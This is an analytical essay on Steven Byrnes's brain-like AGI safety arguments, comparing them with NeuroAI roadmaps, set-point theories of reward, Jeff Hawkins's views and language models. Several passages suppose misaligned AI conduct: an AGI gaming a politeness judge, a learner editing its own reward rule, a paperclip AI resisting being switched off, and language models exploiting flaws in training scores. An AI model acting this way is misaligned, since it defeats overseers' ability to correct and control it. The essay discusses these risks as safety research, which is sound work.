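*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap of ways neuroscience could make AI safer, proposes training systems on a sequence of tasks in roughly the order in which animals evolved the abilities, from moving around to cooperating. In its example, a search has 20 yes-or-no choices, and so about a million possible paths. Four known waypoints on the right path divide it into five stretches of four choices. Each stretch has 16 possible paths, so the search covers at most 80. This saving depends on knowing the waypoints, and we can only guess at them from the history of evolution. Mineault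 and colleagues hope that systems trained this way would share our basic social behaviour and be easier to align, just as dogs were easier to domesticate because they were social mammals. The systems' concepts would still be unlabelled, although some might turn up in predictable places.

Designers can also give the steering part detectors that no animal has. Byrnes thinks a detector for human speech would be trivial to build with today's tools, and that an AGI might need one early on to keep its attention on people. Similarly, a language model could judge whether the AGI has been polite to someone, as one can when training other language models. This weakens Byrnes's premise about naming, but the loopholes remain, because the AGI would learn to do whatever the judge scores highly, and that behavior may only look polite.

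Designers could also search the trained network for the concept, as interpretability researchers do. Byrnes supports this work but doubts that it will be enough. Some knowledge may be hard to describe, such as the many small habits of a charismatic salesperson. There would also be millions of entries to examine, and at ten minutes each, a million would take one person more than 80 working years. Software could speed this up, but the AGI would keep learning in the meantime, so a concept might change after researchers had found it. Designers could stop the learning, but the AGI would then lose one of the abilities that make a brain-like system attractive, and a competitor might let its own system keep learning.

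Designers have less control over what the AGI experiences. Byrnes compares the training they provide to a childhood. Children who move to a distant city often drop the habits their parents taught them. He suggests assuming that an AGI's early training will likewise stop mattering eventually, leaving its reward function and the real world to determine its behavior. That may be too pessimistic, since a songbird's early memory of a song becomes a lasting standard for its own singing. If designers knew how the bird does this, they might be able to make some early lessons permanent.

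A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* raised a different worry, that a very capable system that heavily optimises any single score will be driven to extremes. On this view the reward function is only one design choice among several, along with pretraining, limits on what the system can do, and interpretability. Byrnes also mentions the training environment and other design choices alongside the reward. He expects reward to shape what a brain-like AGI wants, and its decisions to follow from those wants, not solely from how much reward it will get. The worry may therefore be less serious for a brain-like AGI than for a system that directly optimises its score, but nobody knows by how much.

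### Three uses of the brain

In this argument, the brain is proof that a certain kind of design can reach general intelligence, a guide to how hard such a design would be to build, and a source to copy from.

Humans developed language, science and a world economy with no help from a more intelligent species. If the brain is a learner with a built-in reward function, then at least one such learner can be generally intelligent. Some critics reply that intelligence needs a body or a society. Byrnes answers that engineers could supply a simulated body and simulated hormones, and could run many AGIs that cooperate. The argument holds whichever tissue contains the learner, but it depends on how the learner starts. If evolution had pretrained the cortex, the human example would show only that a pretrained learner can get this far, and engineers might have to repeat some of evolution's work.

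Byrnes thinks the brain gives reasons to believe that AGI may not be far off. He argues that a learning algorithm is much simpler than what it learns, because it has to rely on very general regularities, such as that things consist of other things. People used theirs to invent quantum mechanics, which evolution cannot have prepared them for. The steering part might also be easy to build if it only had to make the system intelligent, without also making it safe. It would probably need a curiosity drive early on, before the system had learned that new information is useful. Byrnes puts brain-like superintelligence 5 to 25 years away but adds that it could be sooner or later, so the forecast is not very informative. His argument about simplicity is better, and it holds wherever in the brain learning happens.

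Some of Byrnes's supporting evidence comes from anatomy. People can live independently and hold down a job without a cerebellum, so an AGI may not need a counterpart. He also compares the telencephalon's share of the brain across species, which is 87% in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 77% in certain parrots, 51% in chickens, 45% in crocodiles and 22% in frogs. He infers that flexible behaviour needs a very large learner. This uses the size of the telencephalon to measure the size of the learner, so the comparison would be weaker evidence if much of the telencephalon did something other than learn. But engineers can test the effect of size directly by building artificial learners of different sizes.

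Using the brain as proof that such a design can work, or to estimate how hard it would be to build, depends on the algorithmic claim. Claims about where learning and steering happen in the brain are at most evidence for it. Copying the brain also requires those location claims to be true, because researchers need to know which circuits to study.

### Copying social instincts

Byrnes would most like to copy social instincts. In *Reward Function Design*, he describes them as apparent proof that some reward functions do not produce ruthless power-seekers. Humans are an uneven example, though. Mineault and colleagues point to warfare and people's preference for their own group, and they note that copying even an admirable mind such as Gandhi's would raise hard questions about values. They want to copy selectively, keeping cooperation and leaving out traits such as aggression. Byrnes suspects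 that sociopaths have much the same social circuits as other people, but with different strengths. If so, copying the circuits would not be enough without also getting the strengths right.

*We need a field of Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) says that almost nobody in NeuroAI, the field that connects neuroscience with AI, studies the reward function itself, which Byrnes says mainly involves the hypothalamus and brainstem. In rodents, researchers have found small groups of hypothalamic cells that control fighting, parenting and seeking company. Mineault and colleagues say that the pathways for food reward are relatively well understood, partly because drug companies target them to treat obesity, but that scientists know little about rewards for affection, social recognition and parental care.

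The argument about AGI is the same whether the amygdala or the superior colliculus first recognises a face. But a team trying to reproduce an instinct that depends on faces would have to record from the right region, and a wrong map would waste its effort.

A team that mapped only a songbird's hypothalamus and brainstem, even completely, would not find the song the bird learns to copy. According to Mineault and colleagues, the signal that scores a young bird's practice notes comes from cortical areas involved in learning the older bird's song, and then passes to dopamine cells. They suggest that human brains may compute other learned rewards, such as aesthetic or cultural values, in a similar way. Byrnes could still be right that all motives ultimately come from the steering part, since something inborn has to make the cortical signal count as a reward.

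We can't skip the anatomy and work out people's rewards from their behaviour alone. As Sennesh and Ramstead (2025) explain in *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, behaviour depends on beliefs as well as values, so nobody can recover the values without knowing the beliefs. Suppose one woman thinks there is a 10% chance of rain and would pay $10 not to get soaked, while another thinks the chance is 50% and would pay $2. An umbrella is worth $1 to each of them, so watching them buy umbrellas doesn't tell us how much each of them minds the rain. Byrnes also points out, in the comments on *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, that even an AGI built to learn and adopt human values would need some way to tell which parts of its unlabelled network stand for humans.

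Brain recordings are similarly ambiguous. Mineault and colleagues cite a study in which a model trained to predict the next word and a model trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting the brain responses of people listening to podcasts. The recordings therefore give no reason to prefer either task as an account of what the brain's language areas are trained to do. These experiments concern how the cortex is trained, not inborn drives, but they suggest that tracing circuits will be more informative than fitting models to behaviour or brain activity. Mineault and colleagues likewise recommend tracing which cortical inputs reach the dopamine cells.

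The Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* discusses Byrnes's distinction between "controlled AGI" and "social-instinct AGI". Designers of controlled AGI would try to give it a motive they choose, such as doing what its supervisor wants. They would at most take inspiration from the hypothalamus rather than copy it, so mistakes about where the steering part is located in the brain matter little to them.

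### Is one level enough?

Mineault and colleagues doubt that safety researchers can settle on one of Marr's levels, and recommend working on all of them at once. They assign the brain's reward and other training signals to the computational level, models of the senses to the algorithmic level, and detailed simulations of nerve cells to the implementational level. Simulating the whole brain cell by cell is probably many years away and would be very inefficient. But it is hard to predict which properties of the brain make people behave safely, so a project confined to the computational or algorithmic level might leave out something essential.

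This advice is compatible with sorting objections by level, unless the sorting is supposed to show that tissue never matters. Tissue does matter for copying. If people are kind partly because of how fast a hormone spreads or how long its effect lasts, a programmer who copied only the rule "helping a friend feels good" would miss that cause. The argument that motives are hard to choose doesn't depend on such details, because it applies to any learner with unlabelled concepts and a written reward function. Mineault and colleagues also say that selective copying is easiest at the computational and algorithmic levels, and they call training objectives an "implementation-free" way to specify goals. They differ from Byrnes mostly on how confidently anyone can say which details are safe to ignore.

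Later work has not removed that uncertainty. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) also draws on the brain to make AI safer, but proposes adding actions, structures built from reusable parts, and a memory for particular events to today's large models. Byrnes would expect these architectural changes to make a system more capable without determining its goals. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) still lists as open questions which components of biology AI needs to perform well and how to design certifiably safe robots.

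### Sorting the objections

| Objection | Level | Premise it touches | Effect on the design of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some structures are in the wrong part | Implementational | None | None, unless designers copy the circuits |
| The split resembles the triune brain | None, since it concerns evolutionary history | None | None |
| The hypothalamus changes with experience | Algorithmic | Motives come from a written reward function | Small: the code may need variables that experience can set |
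| The cortex is pre-wired | Algorithmic | Concepts are learned, and code cannot name them | Large only if the wiring picks out particular concepts |
| Signals run in both directions | Algorithmic | Motives come from a written reward function | Designers must decide when the reward code trusts the learner |
| The brain has no reward function | Computational | Motives come from a written reward function | Changes the form of the code, and perhaps how much of the standard designers control |

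The objection that the cortex is pre-wired deserves the most caution. The inborn edge detectors of ferrets and kittens give them a head start, and an engineer can give an artificial network the same head start without learning anything about its motives. But if the human cortex had inborn cells for "friend", evolution would have avoided the problem of unlabelled concepts, and copying the steering part alone would not reproduce our social instincts. Designers of a blank learner would still face that problem, but they would have a good reason to reconsider starting blank. The closest discovery so far is the chick's face cells.

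Two-way signals between the learning and steering parts create a practical problem. In Byrnes's model, the steering part sometimes overrides the learner's estimates, so designers would have to write the rule for when it does. They would also have to keep the learner from changing that rule, because a program that can edit files might be able to change it.

### "The brain has no reward function"

This objection targets the computational level, because it denies that the brain's problem is to collect as much reward as possible. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield observe that animals in nature aren't awarded points as players of a video game are. An animal has only sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and has to work out what they are worth, a problem they call "the reward paradox". They propose that animals compare their present state with a desired state, or set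 point, on several scales at once, and act to reduce the distance. Sennesh and Ramstead add that no organism simply gathers as much food or juice as it can. In their account, animals move towards whatever improves the state of the body, much as a worm follows a scent.

However, a set point can define a reward. In the theory that *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews, an animal's drive is its distance from the set point, and the reward for an action is the amount by which the drive falls. Suppose the set point for water is 10 units. An animal at 4 that drinks 3 units reduces the distance from 6 to 3, so its reward is 3. An animal at 9 that drinks 3 units overshoots to 12, which increases the distance from 1 to 2, so its reward is −1. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge that for a thirsty animal in a laboratory this is mathematically the same as an ordinary reward,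 and that the two differ only as the animal approaches its set point.

Byrnes already treats reward as something the brain calculates from the state of the body, as in his explanation of the rats that sought out salt. Sennesh has argued with him against the term because it suggests that reward is stuff in the environment. Byrnes keeps it because AI researchers would call such an algorithm reinforcement learning if they saw it as code. This disagreement is mostly about words. The premise about designers also survives, because somebody would still need to choose the set points of an AGI that had them. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) notes that engineers provide the reward function in AI, whereas theories of this kind attribute an animal's set points to evolution.

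Giving an AI drives with set points might make it safer. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI that wants as many paper clips as possible turns everything, including people, into paper clips. Mineault and colleagues suggest that set points would probably prevent this, because the reward for each extra clip would fall. An AI with a set point of 100 clips would gain nothing from the 101st. But if it wanted to be sure of having 100 clips next year, it would still have a reason to stop people from taking them or switching it off.

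Juechems and Summerfield also go beyond terminology in suggesting that people form new set points as they learn, for example for financial stability or moral worth. Byrnes would presumably trace these to inborn drives such as the wish for approval, and the proposal doesn't rule that out. If learning can add entirely new set points, though, an AGI of this kind could acquire goals that nobody had written into its reward function. That would contradict the premise that all motives come from the written code, and it would make the designers' problem harder.

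### Hawkins and Byrnes on risk

Jeff Hawkins divides the brain in nearly the same way as Byrnes but reaches the opposite conclusion about the danger of AGI. In his book *A Thousand Brains*, he argues that the neocortex builds a model of the world and has no goals of its own. He concludes that a machine built like a neocortex, without the drives of the old brain, would be safe.

Byrnes does not dispute that a cortex alone might be harmless, but he replies that "a cortex by itself was never the plan", because any AGI that does useful things will need some steering part, if only to make it curious and direct its attention. Its safety then depends on what the designers put there. He also finds a contradiction in the book. Hawkins identifies "us" with the neocortex's model and hopes that we will pursue a better future instead of obeying the old brain, but a model with no goals cannot hope for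 anything.

The two men disagree about whether a system with no drives could be useful enough that people would not go on to add them. Better anatomy will not settle this, because they could agree on every structure in the brain and still disagree. Byrnes thinks such a system could not be useful enough, and that a company that stopped there would lose to one that added goals. Language models are a difficult case for his view, because a model that has only learned to predict text has no reward function, yet with a suitable prompt it can write a program or answer a letter.

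### How far the argument applies to language models

In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes argues that language models can often follow instructions sensibly because they imitate in a way unlike anything in biology. When a language model predicts the next word, it outputs that prediction as its own next word, whereas a person in the audience who predicts that a soprano will hit a high note doesn't start singing. He also argues that language models' success at following instructions tells us little about brain-like AGI.

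The premise about unlabelled concepts still applies to language models, but more weakly. Researchers at Anthropic analysed Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found patterns of activity that represent emotions and influence what the model does. Nobody had labelled these patterns in advance, but researchers could find them after training. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so the patterns stay where researchers found them, whereas a brain-like AGI would keep changing. The evidence is also harder to sort by Marr's levels because, as Ku and colleagues point out, algorithm and implementation are less distinct in neural networks. A pattern of artificial neurons that represents fear could belong to either level.

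The premise that all motives come from a written reward function fits language models badly. Much of their behaviour comes from human writing, and Anthropic says that training also pushes them to act like a character with human-like traits. Their default motives, if that is the right word, should therefore be more human than those Byrnes expects of a brain-like AGI. More human motives aren't necessarily safe, since human writing includes many liars and bullies.

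Reinforcement learning brings language models closer to Byrnes's argument, because a model can learn to exploit flaws in the score as the imaginary program exploited its bank balance. *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment*, which Byrnes published in August 2026, ties the ways language models go wrong to the different scores used in training them, judging by its title. Human societies can work things out far beyond what people already know, but he claimed at the start of that year that imitation keeps language models from doing the same. If a language model does get that far, either he is wrong about the limit or reinforcement learning has given the model the ability it lacked. In the second case, by his own reasoning, the fact that the model learned by imitating people would no longer be reassuring about the abilities that matter most.
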